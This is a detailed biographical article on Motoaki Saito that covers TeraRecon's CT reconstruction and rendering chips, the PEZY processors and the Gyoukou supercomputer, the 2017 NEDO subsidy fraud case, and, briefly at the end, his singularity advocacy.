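# Motoaki Saito: from radiologist to supercomputer entrepreneur

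## Radiology and the founding of TeraRecon

Motoaki Saito (齊藤元章) is a Japanese radiologist and entrepreneur. He founded TeraRecon, a California company that makes systems for viewing medical scans in three dimensions, and later a group of Japanese companies that designed processors and built supercomputers around them. He also became known in Japan as an advocate of the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses humanity's and change becomes too fast to predict.

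In 1994 and 1995 Saito headed three firms in Tokyo. He founded TeraRecon in April 1997 and was its chief executive until April 2009. His processor company, PEZY Computing, dates from January 2010, and three sister companies followed between 2013 and 2016, according to Saito's (2017) slides on the group's work, *日本独自技術によりプレ・シンギュラリティ、シンギュラリティ実現を目指す、研究開発型ベンチャー企業群の取り組み*. By late 2017 the group's largest machine, Gyoukou, ranked fourth among the world's supercomputers, as Feldman (2017) noted in *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*. On 5 December of that year Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito, then 49, on suspicion of subsidy fraud, The Japan Times (2017) reported.

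Engineers measure the speed of such machines in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. Computers store a floating-point number as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers counts as one operation. A megaFLOPS is 10^6 FLOPS, a gigaFLOPS 10^9, a teraFLOPS 10^12, a petaFLOPS 10^15 and an exaFLOPS 10^18. The fastest single chip that Saito lists from his years in medical imaging, from 2005, ran at 13.3 gigaFLOPS. Gyoukou ran at 19.4 petaFLOPS in 2017, about 1.5 million times as fast.

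### Medical training and the Tokyo firms

Saito holds a medical degree and a doctorate, but TeraRecon's press releases and his own slides, which list him as "M.D., Ph.D.", don't give the university or year. *Innovating the Medical Industry through Technology Advancement*, which Saito presented at an innovation conference in about 2006, describes TeraRecon's founder as a "visionary radiologist with engineering background". Based on his age at the arrest, he was born in 1967 or 1968, so he was in his mid-twenties when he took charge of his first company.

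That company was Meditechs, in 1994. JAM System and AMT followed in 1995. Health Imaging's *TeraRecon elects new board, appoints new CEO*, which drew on information from TeraRecon, lists him as president of all three, but he may not have founded them, and it is unclear what they sold. The dates fit his own account of three years of basic research and development in Tokyo before TeraRecon. They also fit Saito's (2015) slides on his supercomputer work, *民間ベンチャー企業による、小規模スーパーコンピュータ開発の取り組み*, which date the start of his processor development to 1995 and the first design to 1997. He therefore probably began designing chips while he was running the Tokyo firms.

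Saito did not work alone. The 2015 slides credit all the listed chips to "two founders" without naming the second. The trade journalist Ridley (2020) likewise wrote in *TeraRecon acquired by AI group SymphonyAI* that "Japanese radiologists" had founded the company.

Saito explained to the conference why a radiologist would make processors, describing the process as a loop. A doctor who knows engineering thinks of a new use for a scanner. The use needs more computing power than any available processor provides, so the doctor raises money and builds one that can handle it. The new processor frees the doctor to imagine further uses, and the next idea requires a faster one. Saito wanted Japan to follow this pattern. The country certified more than 6,000 new doctors a year, each of whom would treat some thousands of patients in a career. He proposed steering a few percent of them into work between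 medicine and engineering, where a single innovator might reach millions or billions of patients.

### How a scanner's projections become a solid image

The problem that TeraRecon's first processors addressed comes from computed tomography, or CT. In a CT scanner an X-ray tube circles the patient while a detector on the far side records how much of the beam gets through. Tissue weakens the beam exponentially. If I₀ is the intensity that leaves the tube, I the intensity that arrives, and μ the absorption at each point along the way, then

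I = I₀ · exp(−∫ μ ds), and so ln(I₀/I) = ∫ μ ds.

Taking the logarithm turns every detector reading into a sum of the absorption along one line. All the readings from one tube position make up a projection. A projection doesn't record depth, and a small dense object can give the same sum as a large faint one. The scanner therefore takes hundreds of projections from different angles, and a computer calculates μ at every point in the body from these sums.

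To reconstruct the volume, the computer runs each projection through a sharpening filter, smears it back across the volume along the lines it came from, and adds up the smears. The total grows where many lines cross a dense spot. Back-projection without the filter gives a blurred picture, because every dense spot also leaves a haze around itself. The filter strengthens fine detail just enough to cancel the haze.

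For a long time, CT image reconstruction was mostly a two-dimensional problem. Scanners had one row of detectors and a thin, fan-shaped beam, so the computer could treat each slice of the body separately. The multislice scanners that spread from the late 1990s had several rows and a cone-shaped beam, whose outer rays cut through neighbouring slices at a slant. Software can more or less ignore the slant when there are only a few rows, but with many rows, ignoring it causes streaks and distortions. Cone-beam reconstruction corrects each reading for the angle of its ray and back-projects through the whole volume at once.

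Reconstructing the image takes a lot of arithmetic. For every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) and every projection, the computer has to find where the line from the X-ray tube through the voxel meets the detector, interpolate between the nearest detector values, weight the result for distance, and add it to the voxel's running total. A volume of 512 × 512 × 512 has about 134 million voxels, so 1,000 projections require 1.34 × 10^11 updates. At ten operations per update, a low estimate, the job takes 1.34 × 10^12 operations.

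A personal computer of the late 1990s that sustained 100 megaFLOPS would have needed about 3.7 hours to process the full volume. Finishing in one minute would have required some 22 gigaFLOPS. The same computer could have processed a single 512 × 512 slice in 26 seconds, which is why ordinary computers were adequate for older scanners. At four bytes per voxel, the full volume also takes up half a gigabyte of memory, more than most PCs had at the time.

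No voxel's total depends on any other voxel's, so a designer can divide the volume into blocks and give each block to a different processor.

### The Xtrillion processor

TeraRecon took that route with a processor called the Xtrillion. In February 2001 the company planned to release the first chips in March, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *TeraRecon acquires Real Time Visualization from Mitsubishi Electric* (2001). By November it had a complete server to show. AuntMinnie's *TeraRecon to unveil cone-beam reconstructor* (2001) said the server ran up to 32 Xtrillion processors in parallel inside a standard PC and could handle 500 to 1,000 projections. TeraRecon claimed that the server kept pace with a multislice scanner's data output and produced volumes that were nearly free of artifacts and equally sharp in all directions.

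Saito's later list of chips allows a rough check on the first claim. The list doesn't give product names, but the date and design of one entry suggest that it is the Xtrillion. It describes a programmable chip from 2001 in which a single long instruction drives eight arithmetic units at 80 MHz. Saito rated it at 160 megaFLOPS and 2 watts. Thirty-two of these chips would deliver about 5.1 gigaFLOPS and finish the example above in a little over four minutes. If all eight units were busy with simpler whole-number arithmetic, the time would fall to about 65 seconds, or half that with 500 projections. Real programs run slower than these peak rates. Still, the server would have cut the work from hours to minutes, and "keeping pace" with a scan that lasts perhaps half a minute looks possible in the lightest case.

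The 2005 chip had eight cores and 40 arithmetic units running at 333 MHz. At 13.3 gigaFLOPS, this single processor could outperform the whole 32-chip array from four years earlier.

### What came from Mitsubishi

Reconstruction produces a block of numbers, and a separate step called volume rendering turns it into a picture. TeraRecon bought most of what it needed for this step. In February 2001 it announced the purchase of Real Time Visualization, a unit that Mitsubishi Electric had formed in 1998 to make graphics boards for PCs. The price was not disclosed, and Mitsubishi became a minority shareholder in TeraRecon.

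Volume rendering sends an imaginary ray from each pixel of the screen into the block. At regular steps along the ray, the computer interpolates the density, looks up a colour and an opacity for it, works out the shading, and blends the result with the earlier samples on that ray. Bone might be white and opaque, for example, and muscle red and nearly transparent. With one sample per voxel, a 512 × 512 × 512 volume takes 134 million samples per picture. A doctor who wants to turn the image smoothly with a mouse needs perhaps 30 pictures a second, or four billion samples a second.

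The unit's VolumePro boards did this with a chip whose pipelines were fixed in hardware. Such a chip cannot run other programs, but each pipeline, once full, can finish one sample every clock cycle. Saito lists the 2001 rendering chip as having four pipelines at 250 MHz. At that rate it could process a billion samples a second, enough to render the large volume about seven times a second, or a volume with half the resolution in each direction about 60 times a second.

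Saito's 2015 slides include a first rendering chip, dated 1999, among the designs of the "two founders". But TeraRecon only bought the VolumePro line in 2001, when Mitsubishi's unit was already selling it, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 1999 chip appears to be the original VolumePro chip, which would make it the work of Mitsubishi's engineers. They probably also did much of the work on the 2001 version, since Saito estimated that a chip took his team a year and a half on average.

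In May 2001, three months after announcing the deal, TeraRecon launched AquariusNET, a server that let doctors view rendered images over a network. Its predecessor was VolumeProNET, which the Mitsubishi unit had already demonstrated at the previous meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. TieCheng Zhao, a physicist who came over with the unit, was co-creator and architect of that earlier server, according to Imaging Technology News (2009); TeraRecon added its knowledge of what doctors needed from the software. The server holds the volume and renders it, while the doctor's PC sends only commands and receives finished pictures. This greatly reduces the data sent over the network, since the example volume is 268 megabytes at two bytes per voxel and one uncompressed colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels is under one megabyte.

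Steve Sandy, TeraRecon's vice president of marketing, had a more ambitious plan in 2001. A central server would store raw scanner data, departmental servers with Xtrillion chips would reconstruct it on request, and PCs with VolumePro boards would display it. A surgeon could then plan an operation without a dedicated workstation. Cost was an obstacle, and Sandy conceded that the company would start with the high end of the market.

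Much of the credit for TeraRecon's commercial success belongs to Robert Taylor, who had run the imaging firm AccuImage Diagnostics and joined in February 2001 to lead the Aquarius business. When Taylor became president in November 2007, Saito said in the announcement from TeraRecon (2007) that Taylor had made Aquarius the company's most successful business. Saito's contribution is clearest in the company's founding, the early reconstruction processors, the fund-raising and the decision to buy the Mitsubishi unit. By about 2006 the company had more than 260 employees in Silicon Valley, Boston and Tokyo, and more than 30 US patents.

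### Leaving the chief executive's post

Saito gave up the presidency in 2007 to work on what he called visionary and strategic questions, but remained chief executive. On 1 April 2009 a newly elected board made Taylor chief executive and Saito chairman and chief technology officer. In TeraRecon's (2009) statement, Saito said he had prepared the change for several years and, after 12 years in charge, looked forward to "resuming my original role of visionary". He promised further engineering work on iNtuition, the company's current viewing platform, and a "next great innovation" after it.

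Six years after the press release, Saito gave a less cheerful account. He wrote that processor development at the medical company, which he did not name, slowed after 2005 because management cut the chip budget first whenever earnings fell. This happened three times and convinced him that he needed a company that worked only on processors. The slowdown is visible in his list of chips, which has ten from 1997 to 2005 and then only one, in 2008. He was chief executive for nearly all of that time, so the cuts came under his own management, though investors or the board may have forced them.

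It is unclear when and on what terms he finally left TeraRecon. PEZY Computing, the dedicated processor company, was founded nine months after the reshuffle.

### TeraRecon under later owners

TeraRecon continued without him, increasingly as a software company. In 2017 it bought McCoy Medical Technologies, a machine-learning developer, and opened a marketplace for medical AI programs. In March 2020, SymphonyAI, a group of companies that sell AI to businesses, bought TeraRecon on undisclosed terms, as Endovascular Today's *SymphonyAI Group Acquires TeraRecon* (2020) reported. Jeff Sorenson, then TeraRecon's president, told Ridley that the company had already built its AI platforms and needed capital and advice to grow.

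In November 2021 SymphonyAI merged TeraRecon into a sister company, the Massachusetts firm ConcertAI, which combines medical records, genomic data and images for clinical research (ConcertAI, 2021). TeraRecon is now a ConcertAI product line, with more than 2,000 customers as of September 2025, according to ConcertAI (2025). Its newer viewing software, TeraRecon AV, simulates heart-valve replacements for surgical planning, can run as an online service, and accepts outside AI models that identify organs in a scan.

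## The PEZY group's processors and supercomputers

PEZY Computing was the dedicated processor company Saito had wanted since the budget cuts at TeraRecon. Its name combines the initials of the prefixes peta, exa, zetta (10^21) and yotta (10^24). The company designs chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. The first, the PEZY-1 of 2012, had 512 cores, the parts of a processor that carry out a program's instructions. It was used in a portable ultrasound scanner, a product close to Saito's earlier work in medical imaging. The PEZY-SC of 2014, which he developed with a public subsidy, was the company's first chip to power a supercomputer.

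### Four small companies

A fast processor needs fast memory and good cooling, and Saito founded a company for each. UltraMemory developed memory chips that sit in a stack on or beside the processor. ExaScaler made cooling tanks and assembled the complete machines. Deep Insights, the last of the four, was to design chips for artificial intelligence. The staff numbers come from Saito's slides of February 2015 and those of March 2017:

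| Company | Founded | Work | Staff, 2015 | Staff, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZY Computing | January 2010 | Processors | 11 | 26 |
| UltraMemory | November 2013 | Stacked memory | 26 | 50 |
| ExaScaler | April 2014 | Immersion cooling, complete machines | 9 | 12 |
| Deep Insights | June 2016 | AI chips | – | about 15 |

Saito deliberately kept the teams small. He modeled them on the Skunk Works, the Lockheed unit that developed the first stealth fighter. He was impressed to read in its director's memoir that about ten people had done the main development work. About half of Saito's employees worked on memory, the only component the group developed that its supercomputers did not end up using.

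By March 2017 the group had built six supercomputers. It had lent five to national research institutes and kept the sixth for its own development work.

### A thousand simple cores

Much of an ordinary processor core does no arithmetic. It guesses which way a program will branch, reorders instructions to save time, and keeps track of data that other cores may have changed. PEZY's engineers left most of this out and used the space for more cores. Yoshifuji, Sakamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation and evaluation of data-compression algorithms for irregular-grid iterative methods*, describe the result. The PEZY-SC has 1,024 cores on a piece of silicon about two centimetres square, and each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle in double precision (about 16 decimal digits, the usual standard in science). At 733 MHz, the theoretical peak is

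1,024 cores × 2 operations × 733 million cycles per second ≈ 1.5 teraFLOPS.

*PEZY-SC4s* (Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2025), a paper by PEZY's own engineers, lists 0.75 teraFLOPS for the same chip, half the earlier figure, without explaining the difference. On LINPACK, the standard supercomputer benchmark, the chip reached slightly more than half of the higher figure.

Each core follows its own stream of instructions. A graphics processor, the usual alternative, applies one instruction to 32 or more numbers at once. If some of those numbers need a different calculation from the rest, it has to run the two calculations in turn, while independent cores can run them at the same time. A PEZY core also handles up to eight threads, or separate sequences of instructions, so when one thread is waiting for data, another can use the arithmetic unit.

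This simplicity makes more work for programmers. The cores keep copies of recently used data in small memories called caches. In most processors, the hardware updates these copies when the original changes. On the PEZY-SC, the programmer has to insert an instruction for this at every point where cores exchange results, and forgetting one can cause a hard-to-find error.

The PEZY-SC2 had 2,048 cores, half the number Saito had planned in 2015. The chip had an area of about 620 square millimetres, and a chip that large is likely to have a manufacturing defect. PEZY therefore switched off 64 cores per chip and used the other 1,984, according to WikiChip Fuse's *The 2,048-core PEZY-SC2 sets a Green500 record*.

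### Why low voltage saves power

A digital circuit stores a 1 by charging a tiny capacitance and a 0 by discharging it. Every charge and discharge turns a little electrical energy into heat. The power that goes into switching is roughly

P = a · C · V² · f,

where C is the total capacitance, V the voltage, f the clock frequency, and a the share of the circuits that switch in a given cycle. The PEZY-SC ran at 0.9 volts and Saito specified 0.8 volts for the PEZY-SC2. Since (0.8/0.9)² ≈ 0.79, this change alone cuts the switching energy by about 21%.

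Saito estimated that the PEZY-SC used 60 watts, of which 50 went into switching and 10 leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. At 0.8 volts and the same clock speed, switching would take 39.5 watts. Even if leakage stayed the same, the total would fall to about 49.5 watts. The real PEZY-SC2 also had smaller transistors with less capacitance, which reduces switching power further.

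Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the clock has to slow down too. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and if the slower clock allows a 10% lower voltage, they use 19% less switching power. But this takes twice the silicon and only works for programs that split into many parallel parts.

### Liquid cooling and wireless memory

ExaScaler submerged its circuit boards in Fluorinert, a fluorocarbon liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Saito had first considered oil. He also considered a liquid that boils on the chips and carries heat away as vapour, but found it inefficient to cool the vapour down again. The Fluorinert he chose boils at 174 °C, so it stays liquid. In his experiments it kept the surfaces of the main chips below 40 °C. Cool transistors leak less current, and the boards can sit close together because they don't need fans or air ducts.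 Yoshifuji and colleagues, however, credited most of the machines' energy efficiency to the processor, and noted that the liquid is expensive and potentially a greenhouse gas.

The memory plan was more radical. Stacked chips normally exchange data through vertical metal connections in the silicon. UltraMemory used a technique from Keio University that replaces those connections with pairs of small coils. A changing current in one coil creates a magnetic field, which passes through the thin silicon and induces a signal in the next chip's coil. Saito planned four such memory stacks for each PEZY-SC2, with a combined bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second.

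The PEZY-SC2 had the connections for these stacks, but its supercomputers used ordinary memory modules at 76.8 gigabytes per second, about a twenty-seventh of the planned bandwidth. *Implementation and Performance of Barnes-Hut N-body algorithm* (Iwasawa, Namekata and colleagues, 2019), co-written by engineers from PEZY and ExaScaler, gives this figure. It also reports that the six general-purpose cores on each chip, which were supposed to run the operating system, were out of use. One Intel Xeon processor did that job for every eight PEZY chips, over a link that gave each chip only 2 gigabytes per second.

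### From Suiren to Gyoukou

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on LINPACK, a benchmark in which the machine solves a huge system of linear equations. The Green500 ranks them by LINPACK speed per watt. Saito thought a start-up could not build a large machine, so he had to get the most out of a small one. A small machine can win the Green500.

Saito's first supercomputer, Suiren ("water lily"), went to KEK, Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, in October 2014. The team had developed everything except the processor in seven months. The first PEZY-SC samples arrived on 12 August, and the engineers worked many nights through October. Junichiro Makino of RIKEN, a national research institute, supplied the LINPACK program and helped to adapt it. Saito was aiming for 8 gigaFLOPS per watt and got 4.95, or 191 teraFLOPS on 38.6 kilowatts. The causes he listed included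 wasteful power converters, early boards on which he couldn't lower the voltage, and calculations that the team hadn't had time to move off the Xeons. Suiren still came second on the Green500, behind a German machine that reached 5.27 gigaFLOPS per watt.

Shoubu ("iris") followed at RIKEN in 2015, just as hurriedly. According to *GREEN500への軌跡と展開* (Kurokawa and Torii, 2015), RIKEN first heard of the proposal on 9 April, and the cooling tanks arrived on 7 June. The first tank completed a LINPACK run on 18 June, nine days before the TOP500 deadline. The team measured 6.83 gigaFLOPS per watt for the Green500, then found that the submission website was still open, measured again and got 7.03. Shoubu came first in the final ranking (TOP500, 2015), ahead of two machines at KEK, Suiren Blue (6.84) and a better-tuned Suiren (6.22).

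Some of Shoubu's lead depended on the rules, which let teams measure power over only 20% of a run. Its winning result corresponds to just 354 teraFLOPS (7.03 gigaFLOPS per watt × 50.3 kilowatts), while RIKEN (2015) advertised a speed of around 2 petaFLOPS, which was close to the theoretical peak. Tighter measurement rules took effect in 2016. PEZY Computing (2016) expected them to lower the result by about 10%, but it fell by 5%, to 6.67 gigaFLOPS per watt, and Shoubu ranked first again.

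Gyoukou ("dawn light") was far larger. ExaScaler installed it in Yokohama at JAMSTEC, Japan's agency for marine and earth science. In June 2017 a partial version ranked 70th on the TOP500 with 1.68 petaFLOPS. By November it had 10,000 PEZY-SC2 chips in operation and reached 19.14 petaFLOPS, which put it fourth in the world, according to its TOP500 record. It drew 1,350 kilowatts, so its efficiency was

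19.14 × 10^15 FLOPS ÷ 1.35 × 10^6 watts ≈ 14.2 gigaFLOPS per watt.

This was twice Shoubu's 2015 figure and ranked fifth on the Green500. WikiChip Fuse's *PEZY dominates the new Green500 list* (2017) reported that three small machines with the same chip took the top three places at 16.7 to 17.0 gigaFLOPS per watt. Each used about 50 kilowatts.

### How much useful work the machines did

LINPACK suited the PEZY chips unusually well because it performs many operations on each byte of data. A chip can load a block of numbers and compute with it for a long time, so slow memory hardly matters. The Gyoukou run involved solving a system of n = 5,952,000 equations. The coefficients take up 8n² bytes, or about 283 terabytes, and the solution requires about (2/3)n³ = 1.4 × 10^20 operations, or about half a million per byte. At 19.14 petaFLOPS, this takes roughly two hours.

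Many scientific programs reuse their data much less. To simulate the stresses in a car body, for example, an engineer divides it into small elements that each affect only their neighbours. Most of the coefficients in the resulting equations are zero, and the program spends much of its time multiplying the remaining ones by a list of values. Each coefficient is 8 bytes long and is used in only two operations, so the processor has to read about 6 bytes per operation, including the data that records the coefficient's position. The PEZY-SC could read about 75 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 12.5 gigaFLOPS on this task. Yoshifuji and colleagues measured 11.6, less than 1% of the theoretical peak. They raised this to 32.4 by compressing the data, but their test problem had a very regular grid, which compresses better than most real ones.

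Other supercomputers have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In 2016, Xeon machines ran HPCG, a benchmark that consists mainly of such calculations, at 2–3% of their LINPACK speed. Japan's science ministry describes HPCG as closer to real applications than LINPACK, the TOP500 test. The two benchmarks can rank machines quite differently. In June 2026, Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, was ninth on LINPACK and third on HPCG.

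Gravity simulations suit PEZY's design better, because calculating the force between two particles takes dozens of operations on only a few numbers. Iwasawa and colleagues simulated a ring around Saturn with the Barnes-Hut method, which saves work by treating distant groups of particles as single bodies. The standard version would have used less than 1% of the machine's capacity, because sorting the particles into groups overloads the memory and the Xeons. The team therefore reused the groups for several time steps before sorting again. With about 80 billion particles on 8,192 of Gyoukou's chips, the program ran at 10.6 petaFLOPS, or 23% of the peak for the lower-precision arithmetic it mostly used.

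The researchers were developing a faster version, but Gyoukou had been permanently shut down by the end of March 2018. The improved program reached 35.5% of peak performance on the 512 chips of Shoubu system B, close to the 39.7% they achieved on China's TaihuLight, then a much more established machine. This is good evidence that PEZY chips could run a demanding program well after experts reworked it. But the measurements covered only 64 time steps, far too few to learn anything about Saturn's rings.

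Researchers also used the chips to simulate how the Moon formed. *Particle Number Dependence of The N-Body Simulations of Moon Formation* (2018) reports that the PEZY-SC ran the simulations up to about 20 times as fast as a Xeon. Even so, the largest case, with 10 million particles, would have taken up to half a year.

Such examples are few. *PEZY-SC3* (Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) cites five papers for its statement that research centres used PEZY machines for large-scale scientific calculations, but judging by their titles, all five are about programming methods and performance. Kurokawa and Torii had conceded in 2015 that they didn't yet know which applications suited the chip. Gyoukou ran at full scale for less than five months, which left little time to find out.

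### The roadmap and the chips that followed

In March 2017 Saito published a plan for two more generations of processors. The PEZY-SC4, due in 2020, was to have 16,192 cores. The table compares his plan with later figures from Hatta and colleagues. Their figures for the PEZY-SC4s are design values. The planned date of the PEZY-SC3 comes from WikiChip Fuse.

| | PEZY-SC3, planned | PEZY-SC3, delivered | PEZY-SC4, planned | PEZY-SC4s, design |
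|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2026 |
| Cores | 8,096 | 4,096 | 16,192 | 2,048 |
| Operations per core per cycle | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | 21.8 | 19.7 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 12.2 | 1.2 | 24.4 | 3.3 |

The PEZY-SC3 had half the planned cores, but each did twice the work per cycle, so the chip came within 10% of its planned speed. PEZY's engineers widened the cores again for the PEZY-SC4s, moving away from Saito's idea of ever more, very simple cores. The PEZY-SC3 fell much further short on memory, with a tenth of the planned bandwidth. It used a standard type of stacked memory, without magnetic coupling.

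The machines also became smaller. A PEZY-SC3 system ranked 12th on the Green500 in November 2021 with 24.6 gigaFLOPS per watt. Saito had planned for 40. Another PEZY-SC3 system, at a site called NA Simulation, reached 1.95 petaFLOPS, a tenth of Gyoukou's speed. It last appeared on the TOP500 in June 2023, in 481st place.

The "s" in PEZY-SC4s stands for a scaled-down model, according to Chips and Cheese's *PEZY-SC4s at Hot Chips 2025*. The chip existed only as a design when PEZY presented it at that conference in August 2025. In simulations, its cores delivered 115 gigaFLOPS per watt on matrix multiplication. Chips and Cheese estimated about 91 for the whole chip, based on an expected power draw of 270 watts, compared with about 49 for Nvidia's H200 and 110 for AMD's MI300A. If the estimate holds, the PEZY-SC4s will slightly exceed the 82 gigaFLOPS per watt that Saito had promised for the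 PEZY-SC4, but six years late and with less than half the promised speed per chip. PEZY scheduled the release for 2026 and planned a 90-node system with a peak of 8.6 petaFLOPS, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any measured results.

PEZY's most favourable recent result on a real application is in genetics. Hatta and colleagues reported in 2025 that four PEZY-SC3 chips analysed a human genome sample in 33 minutes, while eight Nvidia H100s took 37. The PEZY-SC3 was therefore more than twice as fast per chip on this task, which has many independent threads. The company has also adapted several large language models to run on the chip.

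Naoya Hatta is the lead author on both the 2023 paper and the 2025 presentation, and Saito is not a co-author on either. Hatta and his colleagues at PEZY deserve the credit for the later chips. The team is now working on a PEZY-SC5, which it plans to release in 2027.

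## The subsidy fraud case and its consequences

Saito's companies relied heavily on public money. According to The Japan Times (2018), PEZY Computing and two other firms he ran were due to receive about ¥3.5 billion (some $32 million at the time) in subsidies from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). They were also due ¥6 billion ($54 million) in interest-free loans from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), an arm of the education ministry. The newspaper doesn't name the other two firms, but they were probably ExaScaler and UltraMemory. PEZY's own capital was about ¥940 million, about a tenth of the promised total.

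A company keeps a subsidy but has to repay a loan, so an interest-free loan that is repaid in full costs the state only the lost interest. On ¥6 billion at 1%, that would be ¥60 million a year. Saito's plans called for far more money than either agency had promised. He told the magazine *Seiron* that he wanted to finish a next-generation supercomputer two years ahead of other countries. This would cost about ¥30 billion, and he still had to work out how to raise it.

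### How NEDO pays a subsidy

A NEDO guide for companies with subsidised projects divides their costs into machinery and equipment, labour, other expenses, and outsourced or joint research. A company must submit a report on its results within 61 days of the project's end. NEDO then inspects the work and the accounts, checks the claimed expenses against supporting documents, and sets the final subsidy amount. The guide is undated, so the rules may have differed somewhat in 2014, the year of the payments in the fraud case.

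Such subsidies usually cover a fixed share of a project's costs, which gives a dishonest company a reason to overstate those costs. If the share is two-thirds, a company that spends ¥300 million gets ¥200 million and has to find the other ¥100 million itself. If it claims to have spent ¥450 million, it gets ¥300 million, and the state has unknowingly paid for the whole project. The share in PEZY's case is not known.

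Checking documents is a weak defence against this, because a false bill will match a false delivery slip. To discover the fraud, an inspector would have to contact the supplier or ask to see the goods.

### The arrests and the tax allegation

On 5 December 2017 the special investigation squad of the Tokyo prosecutors, which handles major financial and political crime, raided PEZY's headquarters. It arrested Saito and another PEZY official, Daisuke Suzuki. The Japan Times reported that prosecutors suspected the two men of inflating the company's development expenses to obtain ¥431 million from NEDO. The public broadcaster NHK cancelled a programme about Saito scheduled for the following Monday.

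The headline of Feldman's article the next day described Saito as already charged, but the newspaper report he relied on mentions only an arrest on suspicion. In Japan, prosecutors can usually hold a suspect for about three weeks before they have to indict or release him. A warrant for a different suspected offence starts a new period. In January 2018 the prosecutors served both men with new warrants over another ¥191 million in subsidies.

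Later that month, unnamed sources told The Japan Times that PEZY was also suspected of tax evasion. The company had allegedly overstated what it paid its affiliates for outsourced work and so avoided several hundred million yen in corporate tax. Prosecutors and tax officials were tracing the flow of money.

Companies pay this tax on their profits, so reporting false costs reduces the bill. At Japan's rate at the time, about 30%, a company would have to hide ¥1 billion of profit to evade ¥300 million. That would be a very large profit for a chip developer with 26 employees, although subsidies can also count as taxable income. A false invoice could in principle both raise a subsidy and lower a tax bill, but the sources did not link the tax allegation to the NEDO claims this way. It is unclear whether prosecutors brought tax charges.

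### The ruling against Suzuki

On 19 July 2018 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Suzuki to three years in prison, suspended for four years. He would generally serve the term only if he committed another crime during those four years. Fraud carries up to ten years in Japan, and three years is the longest sentence a court can suspend.

The court found that Suzuki and Saito had colluded to submit to NEDO a false report with inflated development costs. False bills and delivery slips supported the figures, and some of the business partners and affiliates involved did not exist. The Japan Times put the resulting subsidies at about ¥653 million, which NEDO paid in March and April 2014. This is ¥31 million more than the two sums in the arrest warrants combined. The prosecutors may have revised their figures before the trial, but the newspaper doesn't explain the difference.

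Judge Shinichiro Nakajima called the conduct "highly malicious" and said the case had damaged public confidence in state support for industry. He found that Saito had given the instructions to pad the costs, and accepted in mitigation that Suzuki had not played the leading role.

This finding is serious evidence against Saito, but his own trial was still under way, and the judges there had to reach their own conclusion. Suzuki also stood to benefit from a finding that someone else was in charge, so a court hearing only his case might get an incomplete picture of how the two men divided the work.

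A court has probably ruled in Saito's case since then, but searches found no verdict or appeal, so it is unclear whether he was convicted or acquitted. The Japan Times's reports on the arrests and on Suzuki's sentence do not include a plea from Saito, a statement from his lawyers, or an explanation of where the money went.

The reported allegations concern PEZY's accounts, not the performance of its machines. NEDO made the payments months before the first PEZY-SC samples arrived in August 2014, and more than three years before Gyoukou entered the rankings. The case therefore gives no particular reason to doubt the benchmark results. It does make it unclear how much the chips cost to develop, since the court found that the expenses PEZY reported to NEDO were false.

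### The end of Gyoukou and the JST loan

Gyoukou had been at JAMSTEC, the marine science agency, since May 2017. On 13 April 2018 ExaScaler announced that JAMSTEC had ended the contract, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges*. ExaScaler had to remove the machine and restore the previous system as soon as possible. Gyoukou was still officially the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world, because the next TOP500 list was not due until June.

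The timing suggests that the arrests led to the decision, but JAMSTEC's explanation is not known. ExaScaler hoped to restart Gyoukou elsewhere by the end of the year, but the machine apparently never ran again.

JST withdrew its ¥6 billion in funding at about the same time. It had already paid out ¥5.2 billion and wanted this back from ExaScaler, which had employed 12 people a year earlier. It is unclear whether ExaScaler repaid the money.

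WikiChip Fuse reported that JST had granted the loan for the ThruChip Interface, UltraMemory's coil-based link between stacked chips, and for memory that used the interface. It is uncertain how much of the money went into building Gyoukou.

JST said it ended the loan because it doubted whether the technique would come into use. It gave little detail and did not cite the fraud case. Gyoukou had run on ordinary memory modules instead, so JST had technical grounds for concern, although the arrests may well have prompted it to look more closely. ExaScaler replied that the interface was one of its core technologies and that it would keep developing it.

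It is also unclear how much NEDO recovered. Under NEDO's current accounting principles (NEDO, 2024), a company that overcharges has to return the money and can lose access to NEDO's subsidies and new contracts for up to three years. The industry ministry and other government bodies then take the same measures. NEDO may have handled the earlier PEZY case differently. For a group that depended on public research money, such a ban could do more damage than the repayment.

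### Saito and the companies after 2018

Saito stopped being president of PEZY Computing in the first half of 2018 or shortly afterwards. The Japan Times called him president on 21 January and former president on 19 July. It is not clear whether he resigned or the company removed him, or when he left his posts at the sister companies. Saito's slides of March 2017 list a fifth company, Infinite Curation, beside the four that made up the hardware group. Its business and later history are uncertain.

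His professional activity since then is also uncertain. The papers and patents on bladder pharmacology under the name Motoaki Saito belong to a different person, at Kochi University, so they are not evidence of a return to medicine.

PEZY Computing continued to operate without him. In April 2018, days after Gyoukou lost its site, the company said it would keep developing its next processor, the PEZY-SC3, which it delivered in 2020. In June 2025 it announced that its chips could run PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning, and said it wanted to promote generative AI in healthcare.

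## Saito as a public advocate of the singularity

Saito's forecasts build on those of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who popularised the idea of the technological singularity in a 2005 book. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. He argued that each invention makes the next one easier, so technology improves exponentially. Takuya Matsuda, a physicist at Kobe University, brought these dates to a wide Japanese audience with *The 2045 Problem* in 2012. Three years later, "2045" was becoming a catchword, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a series in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu.

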